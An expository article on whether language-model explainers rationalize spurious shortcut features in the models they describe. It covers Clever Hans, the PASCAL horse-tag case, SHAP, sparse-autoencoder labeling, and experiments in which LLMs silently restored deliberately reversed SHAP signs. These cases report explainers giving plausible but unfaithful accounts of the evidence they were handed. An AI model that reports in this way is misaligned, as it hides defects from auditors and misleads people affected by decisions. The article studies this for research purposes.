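# Whether automated explainers rationalize spurious model features as sensible context

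## Shortcut features, automated explainers and how an explanation can hide a defect

An automated explainer is an AI system, usually a language model or a vision-language model, that describes in words what another model, the subject model, responds to. Researchers use explainers because large models have too many parts for people to inspect by hand. One purpose of the descriptions is to expose a subject model that gets its answers in the wrong way. But explainers may systematically turn a subject model's errors into reasons that seem sensible, making a defective model look sound.

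The standard example of right answers obtained in the wrong way is Hans, a horse taught by a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, von Osten. In 1904 Hans answered questions by tapping his forefoot, and he seemed to add fractions, read German and know the calendar. A commission examined him that September and found no trickery. Later that autumn the psychologist Carl Stumpf and two co-workers put him through controlled tests, which one of the co-workers, Pfungst, described in *Clever Hans*. Asked to tap out the number on a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials when no one present could see it.

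Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He could hear the questioner in every trial, but he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in only two (6%) of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly without knowing it, and when the taps reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

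Hans's admirers already had an explanation for his failures. They told visitors that the sensitive animal noticed when a questioner did not know the answer and lost respect for him. Von Osten likewise blamed the failed blinder tests on emotions he imagined in the horse, as Stumpf recalls in the introduction to Pfungst's book. The failures were the best evidence that Hans could not calculate, but the excuse turned them into further evidence of his intelligence.

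Machine-learning researchers named the Clever Hans effect after the horse. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) define it as a model making correct predictions from the wrong features, which standard validation does not detect. Standard validation tests a model on examples held back from the collection it learned from. If a misleading cue runs through the whole collection, the held-back examples contain it too, so a model that relies on the cue passes.

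### The photographer's tag

The best-known machine case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which a classifier must recognise twenty kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, which applies a linear rule to summary statistics of small image patches. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with 81.6% and 80.5% average precision. The researchers then computed a heatmap for each image, showing which pixels contributed most to the answer. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a small copyright tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source.

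About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. When the researchers edited it out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. Users of the benchmark had overlooked the tags for almost a decade.

Each heatmap explains the classifier's decision on only one picture. To learn how the classifier recognized horses in general, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heatmaps by similarity and found four strategies. The classifier detected a horse with its rider, the tag in portrait-format pictures, the tag in landscape-format pictures, or wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. A person still has to look at the clusters and decide which of them are improper.

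The tag is clearly spurious, but it is hard to decide whether the hurdles are. A person who sees a blurred brown shape above a painted pole at a showground is right to lean towards "horse", yet a classifier that relies on the pole could also report a horse on an empty course. Other classes raise the same difficulty. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that it recognised trains by the rails, which are excellent evidence for a train but could mislead the classifier when the track is empty.

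*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges that people use context too, and counts a correlated feature as harmful when it alone is enough to trigger a class without the object in the picture. Its example is a classifier that labels bees on a bird feeder as a hummingbird. By this test, the tag is harmful because it made the classifier label a car as a horse, and the hurdles would be harmful if the empty course also triggered the class. Anyone can run the test, but it only measures how much a feature influences the classification, not whether the feature should influence it at all.

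Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where some subset of the features is relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any feature outside that subset is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The correlation's strength and origin do not matter. It may hold in the world, as waterbirds do appear more often on water, or it may come from the way someone collected the data, as with the tag. A person therefore has to specify which features are relevant. The background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but if the task is to sort the birds in the same images by habitat, the background is relevant and the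 birds' own features are spurious.

Few researchers write the subset down. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed how 287 papers used the word "spurious". Only 4% used the statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. In 44% a correlation counted as spurious because it would not hold on new data, in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% because relying on it could do social or ethical harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it; some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends and is rarely a property of the data alone. The tag is spurious on most of these grounds. The hurdles are spurious on fewer of them, since a human would use them and they would keep working on pictures from other horse shows, though they would fail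 on pictures of horses in a field.

A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, is an input property that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Legitimate context is surrounding information that a competent judge of the task would accept as evidence for the answer. An explainer given only what the subject model responds to cannot distinguish the two, because the distinction depends on what the model is for.

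This gives an explainer many ways to justify a spurious feature, even the copyright tag. The PASCAL pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where, as Samek and Müller note, the horse pictures in particular very often bore a copyright mark. An explainer could cite that fact to make reliance on the tag sound like knowledge about who photographs horses.

### What an explainer works from

Explainers rarely see a subject model's reasoning directly. They receive some intermediate evidence about it and put that evidence into a sentence.

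One common form of evidence is an attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each part of an input pushed a prediction up or down. The heatmaps above are attributions over pixels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the usual choice for tables of data. SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction over the data, and assigns each input feature a positive or negative amount so that the base value and the amounts add up exactly to the prediction. When the model is linear and its inputs are independent, the amount for a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

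Suppose a hospital model gives patients a pneumonia score from 0 to 100, using body temperature, blood oxygen and whether the chest X-ray came from a portable scanner. The average patient has a temperature of 37.5 °C and blood oxygen of 95%, one X-ray in five comes from a portable scanner, and the average score is 20. A new patient arrives with a temperature of 38.0 °C and blood oxygen of 93%, and staff use a portable scanner for the X-ray.

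| Input | Weight in the model | Patient's value minus average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +6 per degree | 38.0 − 37.5 = 0.5 | +3 |
| Blood oxygen | −1 per percentage point | 93 − 95 = −2 | +2 |
| Portable scanner | +40 if used | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | +32 |

The score is 20 + 3 + 2 + 32 = 57, and the scanner accounts for 32 of the 37 points above average. In the hospital that supplied the training data, staff wheeled portable scanners to patients too ill to walk, so use of a portable scanner predicted pneumonia well, even though it isn't a sign of infection. In a clinic that used portable scanners for everyone, the model would add 40 points to every healthy visitor's score. The developers wanted the model to detect the disease, so the scanner is a shortcut feature.

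With a more complicated model, the effect of a feature depends on which others are already known. SHAP therefore adds the features one at a time in every possible order (six orders for three inputs) and averages the change that each feature brings when it enters. It also needs a rule for filling in the features not yet added, and the choice of rule can obscure a shortcut in the attributions themselves, before an explainer describes them. One rule draws the missing values at random from the data, and another uses values that the known features imply. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree only if the inputs are independent. If fever and the portable scanner nearly always went together, the second rule would divide the scanner's 32 points about equally between scanner and temperature, and an explainer accurately describing these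 attributions could report that fever mattered a great deal. Sarpong and Commey also warn against treating attributions as causal effects, because doing so is valid only under assumptions that users seldom state.

Explainers are also applied to a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer of a neural network produces as it processes a text. Here "feature" means a neuron, or a learned direction in the activity, that becomes strongly active on some inputs and stays quiet on others. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns the activity into feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of the feature directions. Training penalises both the difference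 between the original and rebuilt activity and the use of many features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that this objective rewards accurate rebuilding and sparsity. It does not directly reward features that match ideas a person would recognise.

An SAE does not name its features, and it produces between a hundred thousand and ten million of them for a modern model, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). That is too many for anyone to read through, so a program usually collects the passages on which a feature is most active and asks a language model to describe briefly what they have in common. Researchers often check whether the description predicts the feature's activity on other text.

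*DECODE* (2026) gives two features as examples. One is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and evidently tracks mathematics. The other is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", and tracks misspellings. An explainer that overlooked the misspellings might describe the second feature as "words about sending letters", because friends, addresses and receiving things all suggest mail. That description would be false even though it fits all three examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every feature description as a hypothesis, and they rate a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. Testing the feature on correctly spelled words about mail and on misspelled words about cooking would expose the mistake.

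An explainer's prior expectations about what a model ought to respond to have much more influence when it works from activating examples than when it works from an attribution table. The table lists the scanner by name beside its 32 points, so an explainer that reports another cause has departed from its evidence. With activating examples, the explainer must guess the pattern, and several guesses may fit.

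### Omission, substitution and approval

A good explanation of the pneumonia score might read: "The score is high mainly because the X-ray came from a portable scanner. That is not a sign of pneumonia, so the model may be defective." The last sentence is a flag, an explicit statement that a feature the model uses is probably a defect. An explanation can fail to warn the reader in three ways.

Omission is failing to mention the shortcut. For example, the explanation "The patient's temperature of 38.0 °C and blood oxygen of 93% both raised the score" is true, but it accounts for only 5 of the 37 points.

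In substitution, the explainer replaces the shortcut with a sensible but false reason. For example, it might write "The score is high mainly because the patient's blood oxygen is low" when the scanner was the main cause and blood oxygen contributed only 2 points. A doctor will see no reason to question this, since low oxygen is what a doctor would look for.

An explainer that approves of a shortcut names it correctly but presents it as reasonable: "The score is high mainly because the X-ray came from a portable scanner, which makes sense, since hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients." The account of the model and the remark about hospitals are both accurate, but the explainer wrongly treats the scanner as evidence of the disease the model is supposed to detect.

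Only substitution and approval amount to rationalization, which means making a defect look like sound reasoning. An explainer that substitutes gives a good reason the model did not have, and one that approves justifies a bad reason the model did have. An omission leaves the shortcut out, which can happen because the explanation had to be short or because the shortcut did not show up in the evidence. Omissions may do just as much harm, since users in experiments tend to miss shortcuts that nobody has warned them about. Better evidence or more space might fix an omission, but an explainer that substitutes or approves will still do so with better evidence. In practice, a small change in wording can turn an omission into a substitution. If the first sentence had read "the score is high because of the patient's temperature and blood oxygen", it would have been a substitution, because it would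 have attributed the whole score to those two readings.

Substitution and approval also pass different checks. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it is true to what the model does, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats plausibility as agreement between an explanation and the rationale a human would expect, and notes that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. A defective model by definition does not use the expected rationale, so a substituted reason can score well on plausibility because it is false. A test of faithfulness should catch the substitution, but it would pass the approving sentence about the scanner, which describes the model accurately. Catching an approval takes a separate judgement about the task.

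One false explanation does not show that an explainer tends to rationalize. Explainers also make ordinary mistakes, such as reading the wrong row of the table, reporting that the scanner lowered the score, or mentioning the patient's age, which the model never received. A systematic bias would produce errors that favor the sensible reading, but such errors can also occur by chance. In the pneumonia example, the scanner is the only improper input of the three, so an explainer that overlooks it and picks another at random can name only temperature or oxygen. Every such mistake looks like rationalization. A count of sensible-sounding errors among defective models is therefore weak evidence of bias.

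A fairer test would keep the numbers and swap the feature names. In one version the scanner has 32 points and blood oxygen has 2, and in the other the values are reversed. If the explainer misidentifies the largest factor in 10 of 100 cases in both versions, it is only inaccurate. If it makes 4 errors when the largest factor is blood oxygen and 30 when it is the scanner, general inaccuracy doesn't explain the difference. If those 30 explanations name a medical reason instead of the scanner, it is natural to describe the errors as substitution.

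The two versions must also be equally easy to read, which is simple to arrange for a table but much harder for images. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their deep network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding their software had added at the edges of pictures to make them square, typically a strip of plain blue. They missed this when they inspected the heatmaps for all twenty classes by eye, and found it only through clustering. An explainer that labelled the highlighted strip "sky" would be replacing a shortcut with legitimate context, but it might do so only because it can't distinguish padding from sky. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the same explainer can recognise padding when "sky" is not a plausible answer.

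To test whether an explainer is biased toward approving features, its verdicts must be compared with those of competent judges. An explainer that calls every feature reasonable will excuse every shortcut, and one that objects to every feature will excuse none, but neither has weighed the evidence. An explainer shows a bias toward approval if it excuses features the judges reject more often than it condemns features they accept. The judges must agree on the test cases beforehand, so the copyright tag is a good test item and the hurdles are a poor one.

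## Why an explainer might prefer a sensible story

Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which horses appear with riders and low oxygen appears with lung disease. An explainer built on a language model therefore starts with expectations about what a competent model would respond to. Common pipelines do little to limit the influence of those expectations, either through the evidence they supply or through the answers they allow.

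### How a pipeline arrives at one sentence

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Later pipelines copied this pattern. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) summarise the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts through GPT-2, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and recorded how active every neuron was on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

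The explainer is thus shown one excerpt in 12,000. A neuron's strongest responses are often its clearest, but weaker ones may reveal more about what drives it. Suppose a sound classifier's "applause" score rises by 6 points when a clip contains laughter and by only 2 when it contains clapping. A clip with both sounds scores 8, one with only laughter scores 6, and one with only clapping scores 2. Comparing the last two would reveal the shortcut, which is that the classifier relies more on laughter than on clapping. But if the collection holds at least five clips with both sounds, those clips fill all five places, and the explainer is never shown a clip with only one of the sounds.

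*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) similarly describes image neurons using only images above an activation threshold, and acknowledges that these may not fully characterise the neuron. Its method then looks among them for a group that CLIP, a model that compares images by their content, rates as similar. This step can remove images that activate the neuron but look unlike the rest, so the explainer gets a more coherent set than the neuron responds to.

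The explainer's instructions also push it toward a sensible story. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reprints the OpenAI prompt, which starts from the premise that "Each neuron looks for some particular thing in a short document". GPT-4 must "summarize in a single sentence what the neuron is looking for", and the prompt starts the answer with "the main thing the neuron does is to find". In one demonstration, "warm" has an activation of 2 and "affecting" has 6, but the sample answer is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", which ignores "warm". An explainer that imitates this answer will name the main pattern and skip the word that does not fit, though that word may be the first sign of a shortcut. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same wording for models that process both images and text.

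Many neurons have no "main thing" to find, but the explainer still has to write a sentence about each one. Lee and colleagues note that the method fails to explain the vast majority of neurons well, partly because some have no simple function. They tested descriptions by having another language model use them to predict a neuron's activity. For randomly chosen neurons described by GPT-4 with the original prompt, the predictions correlated with the real activity at only about 0.12 on average, where 1 would be perfect.

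Later prompts can be stricter. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) shows the explainer up to five samples and asks it to complete "this neuron activates for ..." in one short sentence, with the guideline "be specific; no hedging". A follow-up by the same researchers, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), keeps that wording. Under this guideline, an explainer that found one reading only slightly more likely than another would have to state it as if it were certain. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) requires "a concise final description" and supplies only texts on which the neuron is active. *LINE* (2026), which describes neurons in vision models, requires "exactly one concept" of one to three words.

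The OpenAI prompt, the "no hedging" prompt and the *LINE* prompt do not offer "no clear pattern" or "probably an artefact" as an answer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) allows the reply "None", but only later, when a language model uses a finished description to predict which texts will activate the neuron.

Some pipelines include a safeguard. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also gives the explainer texts that don't activate the neuron and instructs it to rule out any topic that appears in them. *LINE* looks for what the top-scoring concepts have that the lower-scoring ones lack, and prefers a label that is "specific and falsifiable". OpenAI found that descriptions scored better when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded. But a contrast helps only if it includes the right cases. Clips of traffic contain neither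 laughter nor clapping, so a classifier that doesn't respond to them could still be detecting either one.

It is uncertain how much the wording of a prompt matters. Lee and colleagues tried four new layouts and rated the resulting descriptions themselves, without knowing which layout had produced each one. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, showing plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31 out of 5. With GPT-4, the layouts did not differ significantly. The layouts changed how the prompt presented the activations, not which answers the explainer could give, so the effect of offering "no clear pattern" as an answer is still unknown.

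### When the examples cannot decide

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the explainer's expectations can matter. Suppose the applause classifier learned from recordings of comedy shows, where audiences clap and laugh together. The explainer considers two readings: the classifier responds to applause, or it responds to laughter. Before it receives any clips, the explainer is 95% sure of applause, which is odds of 19 to 1. This starting belief is its prior. Each clip then changes the odds as follows:

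new odds = old odds × (probability of the clip if the classifier responds to applause ÷ probability of the clip if it responds to laughter)

If every clip in the collection contains both sounds, each example is equally likely under either reading. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so an explainer that starts out 95% sure of applause (odds of 19 to 1) stays 95% sure however many clips it examines.

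Now suppose the collection also contains clips with laughter alone, and that seeing one among the examples is ten times more likely if the classifier responds to laughter. Each such clip divides the odds against the laughter explanation by ten, provided the clips are independent evidence.

| Clips with laughter alone | Odds of applause to laughter | Probability of applause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
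| 1 | 19 to 10 | 66% |
| 2 | 19 to 100 | 16% |
| 3 | 19 to 1,000 | 2% |

When the shortcut and the target always occur together, the examples fit both explanations equally well, so the explainer's choice depends on its prior. Two clips that show one without the other overturn a strong prior that thousands of clips showing both would leave unchanged.

Showing only the strongest examples can even increase the explainer's confidence in the wrong reading. Suppose it treats the five clips as a random sample of those that activate the classifier. If the classifier responds to laughter, the explainer predicts that 70% of such clips will contain both laughter and applause, and 30% laughter alone. If the classifier responds to applause, the predicted shares are 97% and 3%. Five clips in a row with both sounds then raise the odds in favor of applause from 19:1 to about 97:1, a probability of 99%. Yet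 the classifier that gives 6 points for laughter and 2 for clapping would yield these same five clips, because clips with laughter alone score too low to be selected.

Batra and colleagues faced a real case of two causes occurring together. They wanted to find features that respond to spatial relations in a picture, such as one object standing to the left of another. They looked for features that were more active when the model answered spatial questions, but those questions contained words like "left" and "above", so a feature might have been responding only to the words. They then replaced the questions with neutral requests such as "Describe how the items are arranged" and kept the features that stayed active, about 60% of the candidates. The other 40% or so apparently depended on the wording. An explainer that saw only the original pictures and questions would have had little basis for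 telling the two groups apart.

People who read heatmaps face the same ambiguity. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who sees a heatmap highlight fat in the liver and concludes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver, a condition the clinician already knows. The paper proposes turning such an impression into a hypothesis that a program can check. For a model that judges whether road scenes are dangerous, the hypothesis might be that at least 80% of the attribution falls on the zebra crossing whenever a picture contains both a crossing and a pedestrian. The program then counts how often this holds. The procedure stops people from generalising from a few heatmaps that match their expectations, but it can't separate two causes that occupy the same pixels.

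### How a bias differs from a lack of evidence

If every clip contains both sounds, an explainer that answers "applause" may be wrong about the classifier, but its answer is reasonable given the evidence. A biased explainer would still answer "applause" after three clips containing only laughter, when the probability of applause has fallen to 2%.

Such a bias could arise in several ways. The prior might be far too strong. An explainer that initially gave applause a probability of 99.99% would still give it 91% after three clips and would reach even odds only after four. Or the explainer might give the evidence too little weight. If it treated each clip as favouring laughter by a factor of two instead of ten, it would still give applause a probability of 70% after three. More clips would eventually correct either error. But an explainer might also weigh the clips properly and still write the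 sensible sentence because such sentences are so common in its training text. More clips would not help in that case. An experimenter can investigate by adding informative clips one at a time and recording when, if ever, the description changes.

A test for bias therefore needs decisive evidence. Altered attribution tables provide it by showing which input mattered most. Agents that run their own experiments can look for it, for instance by giving the classifier a clip that contains only laughter.

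### Reasons that people invent

Psychologists documented people giving sensible but false reasons for their choices long before automated explainers existed. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in such situations judge which causes would plausibly produce the choice, rather than remembering how they decided. The knit or weave of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it, unlike its place on a table.

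An experiment Maier published in 1931, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, closely resembles substitution. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. Most people missed the hardest solution, which was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Then Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of these people denied that the swinging cord had helped and credited the useless hint, which looks more like the solution.

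The most relevant study is by Nisbett and Bellows, and Nisbett and Wilson describe it in detail. Participants read a file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Separate observers, who never saw the file, read one-line summaries of the details and guessed how each would influence the ratings.

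For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that the results differed because everyone knows what ought to affect a judgement of intelligence, such as a good academic record, while the influences on the other ratings were less obvious. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact values are unreliable, but the contrast is large.

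Much like these observers, an automated explainer combines general knowledge with a thin description of the case. The observers did very well when the real causes were the expected ones and failed when they were not. An explainer that relied on plausibility would likewise describe sound models correctly and defective ones incorrectly.

Psychologists have disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also argues that comparing participants' answers with observers' answers is a confounded test of whether people can report their own reasoning. Much of this dispute is about introspection, which is irrelevant to an explainer that describes a different system.

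Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested invented reasons more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% when later detections were included. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. In a follow-up with jam and tea, *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), participants detected no more than a third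 of the swaps.

These results are a reason not to judge an explanation by its confidence or detail. They are weaker evidence that an explainer will invent reasons, because the participants were defending what they thought were their own choices and had been given false information about them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a language model irrationally stuck to its own earlier answer, but not when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. An explainer describing another system should therefore be less prone to this bias, though the bias might return in pipelines that show the explainer its own earlier description and ask for a revision.

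Nisbett and Wilson would also credit people with awareness of their reasons only if their reports were more accurate than the guesses of observers who had just a general description. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets a similar standard for language models that explain human decisions. The evidence must rule out a system that only predicts a choice and then gives a plausible reason for it. An experimenter could apply this control to the applause classifier by withholding the clips, telling the explainer only that the classifier detects applause, and asking what the classifier responds to. A description made with the clips deserves credit only to the extent that it is more accurate than this guess.

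### When a sensible prior is right

A prior in favour of sensible readings can be reasonable. Nisbett and Wilson think people go wrong by applying everyday theories about causes to cases where they do not hold, not because most of those theories are wrong. If 95% of the features an explainer examines respond to the proper cause, it should start with 95% confidence in the sensible reading. If it instead gave both readings equal odds in every ambiguous case, it would raise many false alarms.

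Suppose a model has 950 sensible features and 50 shortcuts, and the examples for each one fit a sensible reading and a shortcut equally well. The sensible reading is likelier because most of the features are sensible. An explainer that always chooses it will be right 950 times, and no other strategy could be expected to do better on the same evidence. But all 50 errors will fall on the shortcuts, so the explainer will flag none of them. If the prompt forbids hedging, the 50 false descriptions will look just like the 950 true ones. The descriptions would give a rough overview of the model but would not help anyone find its defects.

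The remedy is to report the second reading as well as the likelier one. A 5% chance of a shortcut deserves a warning if missing a defect does more than 19 times as much harm as needlessly checking a sound feature. That is more plausible for a medical model than for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

The right prior also varies from one set of features to another. About 40% of the candidates that Batra and colleagues tested with neutral questions failed, so an explainer that began 95% sure that each one responded to the picture would have been badly overconfident. The share of failures may be even higher when auditors examine a model because it has already failed. If half the features are shortcuts, a single clip of laughter alone should reduce the probability of applause to 9%. An explainer that started at 95% would still put it at 66% and, if it were not allowed to hedge, would write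 "applause".

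## Experiments in which language models put a classifier's reasons into words

A table of SHAP values shows which way each feature pushed the prediction, so if a language model reverses a sign when turning the table into prose, the error is not due to a lack of evidence. Researchers have built several systems that write these texts, usually called narratives, because most people affected by an automated decision cannot read the table and prefer a story. Much of the evidence comes from David Martens's group at the University of Antwerp, whose studies share parts of their prompts and method and so are not fully independent.

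### Tables with the signs reversed

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) came across the bias while looking for automatic ways to measure a narrative's quality. They needed faulty narratives to test the measures on.

The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each of three datasets. One classifier predicted whether a football team would win the man of the match award, one whether a German borrower was a good credit risk, and one whether a student would pass. The researchers took 20 cases from each dataset, ten with each outcome. For each case, they gave a language model the predicted probability and the four features with the largest SHAP values, along with each feature's value, average and short description. They prompted the model to write about ten sentences that made clear the features' order of importance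 and the direction of each effect, and to suggest briefly why each feature could have had its effect.

GPT-4o then read each finished narrative and recorded the rank, direction, value and suggested reason for every feature, and a program compared the first three with the table. When the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, this check found errors in all 60. It wrongly reported errors in only one of 60 narratives written by people.

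With genuine tables, the four language models described between 96% and nearly 100% of the directions correctly, about as well as the human writers, who managed 97%. To produce faulty narratives, the researchers then turned the order of the features upside down and reversed every sign. Here is what that does to an invented student whom the classifier expects to fail:

| Size of effect | Original table | Altered table |
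|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Three failed classes lower the chance of passing | Little weekend drinking lowers it |
| 0.08 | Going out very often lowers it | Fifteen absences raise it |
| 0.05 | Fifteen absences lower it | Going out very often raises it |
| 0.03 | Little weekend drinking raises it | Three failed classes raise it |

An accurate account of the altered table would have to report that failing three classes helped this student. The researchers scored the narratives against the original tables, so a model that followed the altered table throughout would get no directions "right". On genuine tables the models had made sign errors in at most about 4% of cases, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues expected about that many reversed signs to come back by accident. Far more did, as the ranges over four runs show:

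| Model | Sign errors on genuine tables | Reversed signs restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–2% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–2% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 0–2% | 15–18% |

Each run covered 60 narratives with four features each, or 240 signs in total. The models restored roughly 36 to 75 signs per run, compared with about ten expected by accident.

The models restored the order of importance in only 1–6% of positions. They followed the altered table's order while changing some of its signs, so a general failure to read the table is unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because a writer can copy the order by going down the rows, and because common knowledge is much clearer about whether failed classes are bad for a student than about whether they matter more than absences.

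Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pooled the 320 student narratives from all models and runs to find out which signs the models restored. The number of previously failed classes had the highest rate of restored signs, ahead of going out and absences. This fits the idea that the models corrected what sounded unreasonable. An active social life could plausibly help or hurt a student, but it is hard to think of a way in which failing classes helps. The restored signs also matched intuition. For example, going out often counted against a student. The researchers warn that this direction was largely fixed in advance, because a feature's original sign depended strongly on whether its value was above or below average. The difference in rates between features is therefore better evidence than the direction of the corrections.

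The suggested reasons gave a less expected result. The researchers measured how plausible each one was by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a sentence is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A sentence has a perplexity of 50 if every token in it has a probability of 1 in 50. For a small version of Llama 3, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 suggested reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity fell for only five. With the altered tables, perplexity fell for the narratives by Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, although the researchers had expected it to rise because the models now had to justify absurd claims. For the other two models, the change ranged from a small fall to a moderate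 rise.

A model that restores a reversed sign can give the usual reason for it. But the models kept about 70–85% of the reversed signs and had to supply reasons for those too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think the models were probably making the text as plausible as possible, so they did more than negate the usual reason. For instance, instead of claiming that failure is good for grades, a writer could suggest that students who have failed before know when to ask for help. Someone screening narratives for implausible claims would not flag that explanation.

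The researchers offer their explanation of the restored signs as a hypothesis. They compare it to a known problem in question answering, where language models answer from what they learned in training even when the text they are given contradicts it, and they call for more thorough work on narratives. The design also allows another explanation. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say they changed only the order and the signs, so the prompt presumably still contained the original prediction. In the example above, three of the four features originally counted against a student whom the classifier expected to fail. After the change, three of the four count in the student's favour, and the table no longer fits the prediction. A model could have restored signs to make the story agree with the prediction, without drawing on anything it had learned about failed classes.

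### Genuine tables and plausible falsehoods

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used unaltered tables, which describe real classifiers, and found many of the same errors that appeared with altered tables. The researchers wanted to know whether narratives serve different social groups equally well, so they studied decisions that people might want to contest. They took 100 adverse decisions from each of four datasets: loans refused in 1970s Germany, promotions refused to employees in Saudi Arabia, remedial classes for Portuguese students, and rejections from law school. The loan classifier predicted bad credit risk. The others predicted that the employee would leave, the student would fail or the applicant would not pass the bar exam, and the researchers attached a hypothetical decision to each prediction.

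At the end of October 2026, five language models wrote narratives of at most 250 words to each person. The researchers prompted them to explain the decision and describe how each of the three most important features had contributed, towards the adverse outcome or against it. A sixth model, from a company whose models had written none of the narratives, extracted the claims. The researchers checked the extractions for 100 narratives and found 94 fully correct. Only one of the six errors concerned the sign of a feature's contribution.

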